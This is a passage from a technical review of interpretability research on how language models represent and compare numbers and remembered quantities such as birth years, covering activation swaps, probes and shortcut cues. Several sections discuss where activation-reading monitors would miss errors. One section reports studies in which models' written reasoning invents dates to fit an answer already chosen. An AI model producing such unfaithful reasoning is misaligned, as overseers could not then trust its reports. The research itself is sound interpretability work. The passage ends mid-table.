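The functions f₁ and f₂ convert the two numbers, y₁ and y₂, into coordinates. Both functions rise with the number, though not in equal steps, and Hindupur and colleagues summarise them with logarithmic curves. The two directions are almost at right angles (cosine −0.08), so each pair of numbers has its own point on a plane. A straight line across the plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second number is larger.

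The activations also contain a curved layout of the numbers, but swapping the coordinate along a single straight direction is enough to change the model's choice. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes a comparison that does use curves, in which attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare the length of a line with its maximum width by rotating one curved representation to line up with another.

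### A position, not a value

Suppose the source prompt contains 60 and 10, and the base prompt contains 3 and 10. Without intervention, the model answers 60 to the source prompt and 10 to the base prompt. When Hindupur and colleagues copy the relevant activations from the source into the base, the model's answer to the base prompt changes from 10 to 3.

The plane shows why. Assume, for illustration, that both functions are base-10 logarithms:

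| Run | Coordinate along v₁ | Coordinate along v₂ | Larger coordinate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (60, 10) | 1.78 | 1.00 | First | 60 |
| Base (3, 10) | 0.48 | 1.00 | Second | 10 |
| Base after interchange | 1.78 | 1.00 | First | 3 |

The comparison now selects the first number, and later layers retrieve the first number from the base prompt, where it is still 3. If the comparison had output the selected value, the answer would have been 60, so the comparison's result is a position in the prompt.

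Some failed swaps support the same conclusion. In one, the source prompt contained 55 and 70, and the base prompt contained 55 and 33. The researchers replaced the base prompt's whole layer-13 activation at the last digit of the second number with the one from the source prompt. The model answered 30. The 3 matches the first digit of 33, where they had changed nothing, and the 0 matches the last digit of 70, whose activation they had copied in. The model had apparently chosen the second number and then copied it one digit at a time.

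### How well the swaps work

In the main tests, the source and base prompts differ in one number, and a successful swap makes the model choose the smaller number in the base prompt. The table shows how often the answer began with the correct digit.

| What they swapped | Where | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation, layer 13 | First number | 7.2% | Not tested |
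| u, layer 13 | First number | 94.0% | Not tested |
| Whole activation, layer 13 | Second number | 0% | 98.0% |
| v₁, in the copying head's output | Second number | 46.0% | 0% |
| v₁, layer 14 before the MLP | Second number | 71.0% | Not tested |
| v₂, layer 13 | Second number | 0% | 79.0% |
| The plane, layer 14 before the MLP | Second number | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole activation, after layer 14 | Second number | 82.5% | 98.5% |
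| Answer direction, layer 15 | Second number | 100% | 65.5% |

Information about the first number's size reaches the second number's position in layer 14. When two prompts differ only in the first number, swapping the whole activation at the second number's position has no effect at the end of layer 13, but it works 82.5 percent of the time at the end of layer 14. Swapping only the two dimensions of the plane works almost as often.

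Hindupur and colleagues also moved the activation around the plane directly. They set its two coordinates to values typical of chosen numbers, in a nine-by-nine grid, and recorded how often the model picked the first number. That frequency changed in bands roughly parallel to the line that separates the two answers, as their account predicts.

The evidence for u is harder to interpret. Replacing the whole activation at the first number also replaces the coordinate along u, yet it works only 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for replacing u alone. Makelov and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an MLP of GPT-2, but the explanation may be less worrying here. The whole swap changes the activation at the last digit but not at the first digit, so later layers may receive contradictory digits. The paper doesn't settle the matter. A second DAS run from a different random start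 found nearly the same u, which shows that the result is stable but not that the model normally uses u.

The case for v₂ is stronger because the researchers chose it as the direction along which the layer-13 activations vary most, not for its effect on the answer. Swapping the whole activation at the same place also works. The researchers had first tried DAS there, but the direction it found partly encoded the outcome of the comparison. A monitor that used such a direction to read the second number would output a mixture of the number and the outcome.

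### From local comparisons to an answer

A single weighted sum could separate the two halves of the plane, but Qwen uses two stages of neurons. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums and a gate:

output = (r·h) × (g·h) × sigmoid(g·h)

The lists g and r hold the neuron's weights, and the sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1. When g·h is strongly negative, the output is close to 0, so each neuron responds mainly in one region of the plane.

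The researchers estimated how much each of the 37,888 neurons in these two MLPs affects the answer. They ranked the neurons once for examples in which the first number differs and once for examples in which the second does. Twelve neurons were in the top 20 of both rankings, six in each layer. Of the six in layer 14, some respond when a number falls in a certain range or when the two numbers are close, and others compare the numbers but only within a limited range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these signals into comparisons that hold across the full range. Their outputs are positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is.

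The researchers tested whether the comparison runs through the twelve neurons by holding the neurons at their original values while swapping the plane. The swap then worked much less often.

Several of the layer-15 neurons write to the answer direction. The researchers fitted this direction on cases where the first number differed, and swapping it worked every time in those cases. When the second number differed, swapping it worked only 65.5 percent of the time, so the direction may capture only part of the model's result.

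### What a monitor could read at each stage

A monitor could read the first number's size along the direction u at that number's last digit. Midway through layer 14, at the second number, it could read both sizes and work out which is larger. After layer 15, it could read which position held the larger number, but not the size of either number.

If the readings were accurate, comparing them would help locate an error. If the numbers were in the wrong order on the plane, the model would have encoded one of them badly. If their order was correct but the position in layer 15 was wrong, that would point to the comparison neurons. If both were correct but the answer was still wrong, the model had probably failed to copy the winning number.

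Such a monitor could miss the error caused by the swap from (60, 10) into (3, 10). It would read 60 and 10 on the plane and "first" in layer 15, and the model would answer with the first number. The readings are consistent with each other and with the answer, but the answer is wrong because the first number in the prompt is 3. The monitor could catch this error only by checking its readings against the prompt, which is impossible for a stored quantity.

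### Three numbers

With three numbers, Qwen seems to ask at each number after the first whether it is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 55, the result is "yes" at 70 and "no" at 55. At the third number, attention heads bring in the sizes of the other two, and the sum has one more term:

x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂) + v₃ f₃(y₃)

Neurons in layers 14 and 15 again make the comparison, and one direction encodes whether the third number is the largest. A head in layer 20 attends from the last token of the prompt to the position of the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may search for the most recent "yes", but they leave the head's mechanism to future work.

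They used 1,500 triples to map the activations and 400 others for the swaps. The swaps too rarely changed the model's answer outright, so the researchers measured how far its preference moved:

position recovery = (preference after the swap − base preference) / (source preference − base preference)

The model's preference is the difference between its scores for two possible first digits. Swapping the second number's size in the activations at the third number's position barely changed this preference. The model seems to work out elsewhere whether the second number is the largest, so a monitor that reads only the third number's position would miss part of the comparison.

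### How far the Qwen result reaches

The full account covers one model, one kind of question and two-digit numbers. For three-digit numbers, the researchers repeated only the analysis of how the model encodes each number. Two DAS runs for u gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.99 for two-digit numbers, and swaps along these directions worked 86 and 80 percent of the time.

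The swaps also left out the hardest pairs, because the numbers had to differ by more than 10 and begin with different digits. This excludes 85 and 87, the last two digits of Cristiano's and Messi's birth years. The model compares such pairs correctly, but the experiments don't show whether it uses the same method.

Most of the swaps test sufficiency, and Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that the model needs any of these directions.

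### Separate codes for size and identity

A much simpler network shows why a model might keep a number's size apart from the information it needs to write the number down. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a network with one attention layer to report the largest number so far in a list of 100 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Its attention favors numbers whose activations have a large dot product with the current one. They split the activation E for each number i into two parts:

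E_i = a_i p + r_i

The direction p is the one along which the activations vary most, and a_i is the coordinate along it. The remainder r_i is at right angles to p. If every activation lay exactly along p, with larger numbers further out, attention would always favor the largest. But the network couldn't then report which number it had found. It scores each possible answer j with a weight list U_j:

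score of j = E_i·U_j = a_i (p·U_j)

a_i scales all the scores by the same positive factor, so the same answer scores highest for every number. The network therefore needs the remainder to identify the number.

Swapping in parts of activations from larger numbers confirmed the split, but imperfectly. Swapping only the coordinate along p should make the network keep choosing the edited number for longer. It did so at 40 percent of the positions where it should have, and it changed which number the network reported at fewer than 1 percent. Swapping the remainder changed the reported number at 92 percent of positions and affected the choice at fewer than 3 percent. Similarly, Qwen still writes 3 after an edit changes the number's apparent size to that of 60.

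A ridge probe predicted the numbers from this network's activations with an R² of 0.981, but its direction was about 77 degrees from p. The remainder also varies with the number, so a probe can use it even though the network relies mainly on p to compare sizes. Hindupur, Fel and Ba chose the ridge penalty by how well the probe predicted the numbers, not by interventions. Ridge regression therefore won't always find a direction as close to the one a model uses as it did for birth years in Llama-2-7B.

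### Numbers with units

Units make it possible for the larger number to belong to the smaller quantity. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on the sum of two differences:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

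Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. In the example, the numbers contribute about 1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when the margin was large and made many more mistakes when it was near zero.

If a model converted both lengths to meters, its preference between the two answers would depend on the margin. Sasaki and colleagues tested this by predicting how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer to the other. For metric lengths with margins between −0.2 and 0.2, the margin explained 2 percent of the variance in the preference. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76 percent.

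Results from interventions with DAS were consistent with this. At every reported layer, swapping subspaces for the difference in numbers and the difference in units steered the answer better than swapping subspaces for the two converted lengths. Each subspace had 512 dimensions, so the experiment doesn't identify a single direction a monitor could track. But it suggests that a probe could read 1.10 m and 1.20 m correctly while the model chose its answer mainly by other means.

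### Numbers in two notations

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports that models that compared numbers perfectly when both used the same notation often failed when one was in scientific notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The researchers studied seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They created 11,200 pairs of numbers with 2 to 9 digits and used 8,000 pairs to fit probes, 1,600 to choose settings and 1,600 for testing.

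Ridge probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number from the activation at its last token. In Mistral-7B, a probe fitted on both notations reached an R² above 0.998, with a median error of about 2.3 percent. As with Zhu and colleagues' addition problems, a prediction based only on the number of digits could have almost as high an R². But its median error would be nearly 60 percent, so the probe must be using much more than the number of digits.

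The probe's direction depended heavily on the notation. A probe fitted on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. A monitor would need to be fitted on examples of every notation that might appear in its input.

Probes were even less accurate on real text. In Mistral-7B, a probe fitted to scientific papers predicted the numbers in such papers with an R² of 0.51 and a median error of 19.06 percent. The researchers suggest that numbers with different roles, such as measurements and section numbers, may lie in different subspaces, so a single linear probe can't decode them all accurately.

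Subtracting one reading from another also works badly for close numbers. Across the seven models, this method became less accurate once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and it did no better than chance when they were within about 15 percent. The years 1985 and 1987, for example, fall well within that range because they differ by only 0.1 percent.

### What the models encode and what they answer

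Yuchi and colleagues also fitted a ranking probe to predict which number is larger directly from the activation at the prompt's last token. For close numbers, this probe was more reliable than subtracting the two readings, and much more reliable in four of the seven models. The researchers take this as a sign that those four models compare the numbers internally.

Accuracy was much lower when the models were asked to state the larger number, with one worked example in the prompt. The table also shows the accuracy of the models' answers after two kinds of fine-tuning. All figures are percent accuracy on the test questions.

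| Model | Ranking probe | Stated answer | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
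| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

Two larger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, got 94 and 92 percent right. The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so they could not fit probes to them.

The gap is partly due to the probe being trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model was given only one example. More examples improved the model's answers, but even with five in the prompt, the open models were still close to chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7 percent.

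The cause of the errors was clearest in Llama-2-7B, which always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in the worked example. When the researchers reversed the example, its choices reversed. The ranking of the two numbers could be read from the model's activations, but it did not determine the model's answer.

Suppose a monitor had flagged every answer on which the ranking probe and Llama-2-7B disagreed in the 1,600 test questions. The model was wrong on 787 questions and the probe on 25, so the monitor would have flagged at least 762 of the model's wrong answers. It would also have passed at least 788 of the 813 correct answers, even though the model chose those by position too. These counts assume that the probe would do equally well on prompts that include the worked example, which was left out of the prompts it read. The monitor would catch nearly all the errors,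 but passing an answer would not show that the model had compared the numbers.

### Training on the probe's loss

In the seven models, ranking probes fitted to the first three layers were more accurate in the models that also gave better answers. This suggested that better internal encodings might cause better answers, although seven models are few for such a correlation. To test the idea, Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned each model in two ways. One used the ordinary language-modelling loss on the training questions. The other added the ranking probe's loss:

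total loss = language-modelling loss + 0.02 × ranking-probe loss

The researchers placed the probe 90 percent of the way through the layers. They used the validation questions to choose this depth and the factor of 0.02. The extra loss adjusts the model's weights, including those in earlier layers, so that the probe can rank the numbers more accurately.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57.3 to 91.6 percent, and adding the probe's loss raised it to 94.8. Six models improved, but the gain for Llama-2-7B was only about 0.1 points, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse. Adding a loss for the magnitude probes did not help, perhaps because those probes were already very accurate on these questions.

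The result shows that training a model to encode the ranking can improve its answers. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the probe's direction to answer, because the added loss gives the whole network a second signal about which number is larger. Yuchi and colleagues write that "probing reveals representation, not usage", and they did not edit the activations while the models answered.

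## How a model compares quantities it remembers

The recall-and-compare hypothesis is that a model answers questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" by recalling a birth year for each name and comparing the years, much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers written in its prompt. A monitor that reads a year from the activations at each name depends on this hypothesis.

A model could also answer without using either year. It might pick the more famous person, favor the name that comes first, tend to say "Yes", or have memorized the answer for this pair.

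### Memorised verdicts

Memorising the result of every pairwise comparison takes far more storage than memorising the numbers. A thousand people have 1,000 birth years but form 499,500 pairs. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on made-up facts to see which solution they would learn. The training data contained individual facts about each entity and some of the conclusions that follow from them.

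The networks learned to compare entities correctly, even entities that had appeared in training only in individual facts, with no comparison results to memorise. They learned this only long after they had fitted the training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. In the trained network, the lower layers retrieve the two values and the upper layers compare them.

The network's accuracy stayed at zero on questions that chain two facts, such as the birth year of Barack's wife, when the entities had appeared in training only in individual facts. The network retrieves the wife in its lower layers and her birth year in its upper layers, so it needs a second copy of the birth year there. Training did not reward storing that copy for these entities. A comparison needs only one copy of each fact, because the network can look up both values in parallel in the lower layers.

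*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) adds that a grokked network may not use such a circuit, and that a network can acquire one without grokking. Transformers can therefore learn recall-and-compare, but researchers have to test whether a particular language model uses it.

### Changing the year a model states

Heinzerling and Inui tested the first step, recall. They chose six numeric properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known entities ("In what year was Nina Foch born?") and saved the activation at the last token of the name, about 30 percent of the way through the layers. They then used partial least squares to fit a probe that predicts the model's answer from that activation, even when the answer is wrong.

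In Llama 2 13B, the probes reached an R² of at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43. Across the models studied, two to six directions were generally enough to reach 95 percent of the best R², and two or three were enough for 80 percent. Probes fitted to shuffled numbers or to random activations failed.

The researchers tried to change the model's answer by adding a multiple of one direction to the activations at the entity's name and nearby tokens, in five neighboring layers. They tested 80 edit sizes on each of 100 new entities per property. The table shows the birth year that Llama 2 13B gave for the philosopher Karl Popper when they edited along three of the directions they had found with partial least squares. Sizes 1 and −1 mark the ends of the range in the fitting data.

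| Edit size | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1955 | 1968 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1930 | 1929 |
| 0 (no edit) | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.6 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |

The stated year mostly rises with the size of the edit, but in jumps. Edits along direction 2 can make Popper's stated birth year later but not earlier. Edits along direction 1, which has the greatest covariance with the stated year, make the year jump back to 1619 and then return to 1815.

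Over all 100 people, the average rank correlation between edit size and stated birth year was 0.84. The correlation was 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. It was 0.88 for elevation, even though its probe was the least accurate of the six. A direction can therefore steer an answer well even if its probe is poor.

The edits also changed the answers to other questions. In Llama 2 13B, editing along the birth-year direction shifted the model's answer for when a person started working as consistently as its answer for when they were born. That is reasonable, since people born later start working later. But in Llama 2 7B, editing along the birth-year direction also shifted the populations the model stated, with a correlation of 0.70.

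Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the 7B model may use a shared scale from small to large for many properties, while the 13B model has more directions specific to one property. They report average effects on the targeted property of 0.65 in the 7B model and 0.85 in the 13B model, with average side effects of 0.53 and 0.58. However, the nine targeted effects in their published matrix for the 13B model average 0.74, not 0.85. Using 0.74, targeted effects exceed side effects by about 0.16 in the 13B model and 0.13 in the 7B model, so the two models hardly differ.

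If different quantities shared a scale, any experiment on comparisons would be harder to interpret, because an edit along the "birth-year" direction might change an answer by making one name count as "more" in general rather than by changing the birth year the model represents. Heinzerling and Inui left open whether models use such directions to work out who was born earlier.

### Editing one side of a comparison

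El-Shangiti and colleagues studied that question using 5,000 entities from Wikidata for each of three properties (birth year, death year and latitude). They asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B for each number, dropped the entities it got wrong, and built 5,000 yes-or-no questions from pairs of the remaining ones. They repeated the birth-year experiment on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage accuracy over ten wordings of each question.

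| Model and property | Recalling the number | Comparing two entities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, birth year | 66.0–72.3 | 50.0–75.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, death year | 60.1–67.0 | 50.1–74.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, latitude | 47.6–72.0 | 37.8–56.0 |
| Mistral 7B, birth year | 72.6–75.4 | 50.0–67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, birth year | 32.6–40.8 | 3.8–58.1 |

These scores are evidence that the models do not always recall and compare the numbers. The comparison questions covered only entities whose numbers the model could recall, so a model that always compared those numbers should be right nearly every time. If Llama 3 8B either compared the years correctly or guessed at random, an accuracy of 75.6 percent would mean that it compared them on about 51 percent of the questions. The same calculation gives 12 percent for latitude.

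For the experiments on activations, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. They fitted partial least squares with five directions, and R² for birth years was above 0.8 in Mistral and Qwen as well as in Llama. The intervention used only the first of the five directions, v, scaled to length 1:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the size of the edit, which was made only at the last token of the second name. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer changed after the edit.

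For birth and death years, the flip rate was clearly higher than for a random direction. For latitude, the difference was small. The edits worked only in roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral, the flip rate peaked around layer 11 and disappeared by about layer 16 of 32. In Qwen, it peaked near layers 3 and 12 and dropped to zero around layer 16 of 28.

Research on factual recall may explain this cutoff. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that information about an entity is available at the entity's own token from the earliest layers, but starts to control the answer at the final token only in much later layers. Once the model has copied the relevant information from the name to later tokens, editing the activations at the name should no longer affect the answer. The cutoff is consistent with recall-and-compare, but it would also appear if the model copied a person's fame instead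 of a birth year.

### What a changed answer shows

El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the models extract a number for each entity and use the two numbers to answer. Their flip rates support a weaker conclusion, because the rates include any changed answer, whether or not it changed in the predicted direction.

Suppose we ask a model "Was X born before Y?" and an edit moves Y's birth year later. If the model compares years, some answers should change from "No" to "Yes", and none from "Yes" to "No". With "after" instead of "before", the changes should go the other way. The table shows three invented edits. Before each edit, the model answers "Yes" to 50 questions and "No" to 50 for each wording.

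| What the edit does | "Before": No to Yes | "Before": Yes to No | "After": No to Yes | "After": Yes to No | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the year later | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| Favors "Yes" | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Scrambles the answer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40% |

All three edits have the same flip rate, but only the first is evidence that the model compares years.

Varying the size of the edit would make the test more demanding. Researchers could first ask the model for the second person's birth year with the edit in place. If the edit moves the stated year 30 years later, it should reverse the order of the two people only when the second was born less than 30 years before the first. Showing that close pairs flip more easily would not be enough, because the model may be less certain about them, and any disturbance flips uncertain answers first. El-Shangiti and colleagues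 did not explore how their results depend on the edit size, α. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues later swapped birth-year coordinates with a numeric target, but they tested the year the model stated, not a comparison.

The random baseline is also fairly easy to beat, because a model may be sensitive to the high-variance directions that partial least squares favors, regardless of what those directions encode. A better control would be a direction fitted in the same way to an unrelated property, especially given the side effects that Heinzerling and Inui found.

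The location of the edit creates another ambiguity. At the last token of the second name, the model has already read both names. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two written numbers at such a position, so an edit at "Messi" might change the result of the comparison directly, without changing the model's representation of Messi's birth year. Editing "Cristiano" instead would avoid this, because a token cannot receive information from later ones.

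The latitude result is weak evidence either way. Llama 3 8B was barely better than chance at comparing latitudes, so it may have been doing hardly any comparison for an edit to disrupt. When a model gives "Yes" and "No" nearly equal probability, its answer also changes easily, which could raise the flip rate for random directions.

Qwen's low scores have a different cause. Random guessing between two answers would score about 50 percent, but Qwen scored below 10 percent on four of the ten wordings. Those four appear to be the ones that asked for "True or False" or "Correct or Incorrect", so Qwen was probably answering in the wrong format. Even with its best wording, Qwen scored only 58.1 percent, so it is a poor model for studying how comparisons work.

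### Models that contradict their own numbers

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked models' comparisons against the numbers the models recall. They tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten properties, including river length, atomic number and number of social media followers. For each pair of entities, they asked which had the larger value and which had the smaller, in six wordings and with the names in both orders. Separately, they asked for each entity's number in three wordings and kept the model's most confident answer.

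Ranking two entities by the numbers a model recalled for them gave the right answer much more often than asking the model to compare them directly. The smallest models' direct comparisons were barely better than chance. Ranking by recalled numbers worked better for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B than for some much larger models, but the larger models were better at direct comparison. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers used the one closest to the truth, which favors the recalled numbers.

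Lehmann and colleagues then measured how much each of three shortcuts affected the comparisons: the order of the two names, fame (based on page views), and word association, meaning how close a river's name, for example, is to words like "longest" in a standard set of word vectors. Famous mountains tend to be tall, so a model that relies on fame can look as if it knows heights. To tell the two apart, they built a balanced set of questions in which each shortcut, and the model's own numbers, gave the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others.

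Their measure was the risk ratio:

risk ratio = (accuracy when the cue points to the right answer) / (accuracy when it points to the wrong one)

The order of the names had the largest effect of the three shortcuts in every model. In Qwen3-1.7B its ratio was almost 2, which could mean 66 percent correct when the right answer was in the favored position and 33 percent otherwise. Fame had ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25 and word association about 1.05 to 1.15. The ratio for the model's own numbers grew with model size, to around 1.5 in the largest models. In most small and mid-sized models, order mattered more than the numbers.

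A simple statistical model that used only the three shortcuts predicted the smallest language models' choices better than those models' own numbers did. In the larger language models, the numbers predicted the choices better, but the shortcuts did nearly as well.

Larger models also relied on their numbers more selectively. The researchers compared questions where only the numbers predicted the model's choice with questions where only the shortcuts did. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the two recalled numbers was about 0.79 standard deviations larger in the first group for the 32-billion-parameter models, but only about 0.04 larger for the smallest models. The larger models tended to follow shortcuts when their numbers were inaccurate or changed with the wording.

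The same model can therefore compare numbers on one question and use a shortcut on another. Shortcuts are most likely when the two numbers are close, which is also when probe readings are least reliable.

Lehmann and colleagues studied only outputs, so some of the contradictions may instead arise because a model recalls one number when asked for it directly and a different one while comparing. This happened in some of the written reasoning they examined from the Qwen3 models. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but the answers still often disagreed with the numbers the models gave separately. In many cases, a model seemed to produce an answer first and then numbers to support it.

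*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found similar behavior in 15 leading models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The researchers used 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one film came out later than another, and sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as contradictory if at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same and the error matched the model's leaning towards "Yes" or "No" on that kind of question. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from 13.49 percent in GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 percent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

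In some of these cases, the model gave different release dates for the same film in the two versions, and each date supported the same "Yes" or "No". Probes could partly predict the leaning from the activations before the reasoning began. The researchers see this as evidence that the answer can come before the dates, though they acknowledge that the wording might instead change which date the model recalls. If the answer comes first, a monitor that checks it against the dates in the written reasoning would miss the problem, because the two would agree.

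### Where stated and stored years meet

A question like "Was Messi born before 1990?" combines a year the model has stored with one given in the question. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studies a related problem, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer depends on the year. The study used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each person and type of fact, it required the model to answer correctly for at least two years whose answers differed.

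They found that the year affects the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, the name's tokens attend to the year, and the activation at the name shifts toward the club for that year. From the middle layers onward, the final token also attends to the year directly, and MLPs in the upper layers use this information to make one club a more likely answer. They measured each route alone by blocking attention to the year from all positions outside that route. The separate effects added up to within 7 percent of the effect of both routes together, which was 69 to 90 percent of the year's full effect.

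The route through the name contributed 64 to 75 percent of the combined effect for facts about political offices and other positions, but only 20 to 46 percent for facts about sports teams.

Copying the activation at the last token of the person's name from a 2020 prompt into a 2010 prompt raised the score of the 2020 club and lowered that of the 2010 club. It hardly changed the scores of clubs from other years. Niwa and colleagues then tested whether the year changes every name's activation in the same way. They averaged the difference between the 2020 and 2010 activations over other people and added that average instead, which reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. Most of what the year changes at the name is therefore specific to the person, so a single year direction shared by all names cannot capture it.

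A date earlier in the prompt can therefore change the activation from which a number monitor's probe reads a birth year. But in "Was Messi born before 1990?", the date comes after the name, so it cannot affect the activations at the name's tokens, and the model can compare the two years only at later tokens. Niwa and colleagues tested only prompts that began with the year.

A name or event can also carry information about a period without encoding a year. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) studied the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B using transcoders, which are networks that approximate an MLP with many simpler features. Some features responded to years in general and others to particular years. A third group linked years to people and events, such as the coronavirus pandemic. A model could use such features to order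 people from different eras without recalling any birth years, and a birth-year probe might pick up the same features.

Govindan and colleagues then reversed the sign of 31 general year features and more than doubled their size. For questions about 2020, this raised the probability of the current answer minus that of the 2020 answer from −0.052 to 0.036. Editing 31 random features instead gave −0.050. The model's answers therefore depend on the year features, although such a large edit may also have pushed the activations outside their usual range.

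A model may also look up an answer when it seems to be comparing two quantities. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* used prompts such as "In 1960 there", which a model continues with "was" for a past year and "will" or "is" for a later one. In OLMo2-7B, swapping a single direction at the last token of the year, at any layer from 4 to 22, could change the tense. The paper suggests that the model retrieves a tense for each year, as it would retrieve a fact about a person, rather than comparing the stated year with the current one.

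Tests that declared a new current year in the prompt suggest that the model doesn't choose tense by comparing the stated year with the year it takes to be current. If it did, declaring a new current year should move the point at which the tense changes. Across 351 target years, these prompts changed the model's answer to a direct question about the current year in 94.6 percent of cases, but moved the tense boundary to the target year in only 1.7 percent. The model could still be comparing each stated year with a second, fixed "current year" that the prompt doesn't change. The successful swaps don't distinguish between these explanations, because changing the stated year should change the tense under either one.

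### Swaps that would separate the explanations

Suppose a model correctly answers "Yes" to "Was Karl Popper born before Gabriel García Márquez?" Popper was born in 1902 and García Márquez in 1927. Swaps can help show how the model reached that answer if they include cases where the possible explanations predict different answers.

Each edit in the table is an interchange along the birth-year direction. The new coordinates come from the actor Steve Harvey (1957), the conductor Hans von Bülow (1830) and the dancer Geoffrey Holder (1930). The last three columns show the answers each explanation predicts.

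| Question | Edit | Years after the edit | Model compares years | Model uses fame or a memorised verdict | Edit only favors "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper before García Márquez? | None | 1902, 1927 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Popper before García Márquez? | Popper gets Harvey's coordinate | 1957, 1927 | No | Yes | No |
| Popper before García Márquez? | Popper gets von Bülow's | 1830, 1927 | Yes | Yes | No |
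| Popper before García Márquez? | Popper gets Holder's, García Márquez gets Harvey's | 1930, 1957 | Yes | Yes | No |
| García Márquez before Popper? | Popper gets Harvey's | 1927, 1957 | Yes | No | No |

The second row distinguishes a model that compares the years from one that relies on fame, recalls a memorised answer or tends to say "Yes". A model might also answer "No" in that row because the edit pushes every answer towards "No", and the last three rows test for that. The fourth row changes both years but keeps their order, so a model that compares years should give the same answer as before.

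Researchers could run a finer series by giving Popper the coordinates of people born closer to 1927. The answer should remain "Yes" with the coordinates of the footballer Tommy Lawton (1919) or the actor Nina Foch (1924), and become "No" with those of Holder (1930) or General Norman Schwarzkopf Jr. (1934). Current birth-year probes are too imprecise for this to work reliably on a single pair, so researchers would have to average over many pairs with the same gaps.

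The people whose coordinates are substituted should also be about as famous as the people they replace. Otherwise, if the direction encodes both birth year and fame, the substitution could change the answer through fame alone.

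## A probe that reads dates the model may not count with

To count the days between two dates, a model needs to know more than which comes first. Fadnavis and colleagues studied how models answer questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" (the right answer is 99). They conclude that a probe can read dates almost perfectly along directions that the model doesn't use for counting. Their experiments support part of this conclusion but don't show what the model counts with instead.

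### Deleting two subspaces

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers and 2,304 entries per activation. The researchers fitted a ridge probe to activations from 3,650 prompts, ten wordings for each day of the year. The probe predicts each day's position on a 365-day circle. The position has two coordinates, each with its own direction, so the probe reads a two-dimensional subspace. At layer 1, the second layer, its R² was 0.981. A probe that identified only the month would reach about 0.977, so the high R² does not imply that the probe is accurate to the day. If the errors are the same size in every direction, its typical error is about six days.

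The researchers also used a version of DAS to search the same layer for a four-dimensional subspace that the model needs for duration questions. They searched with 232 questions and tested with another 100. The table compares this subspace with the probe's and with several other baselines. Accuracy was about 42 percent before any deletion.

| What they deleted at layer 1 | Accuracy lost (points) |
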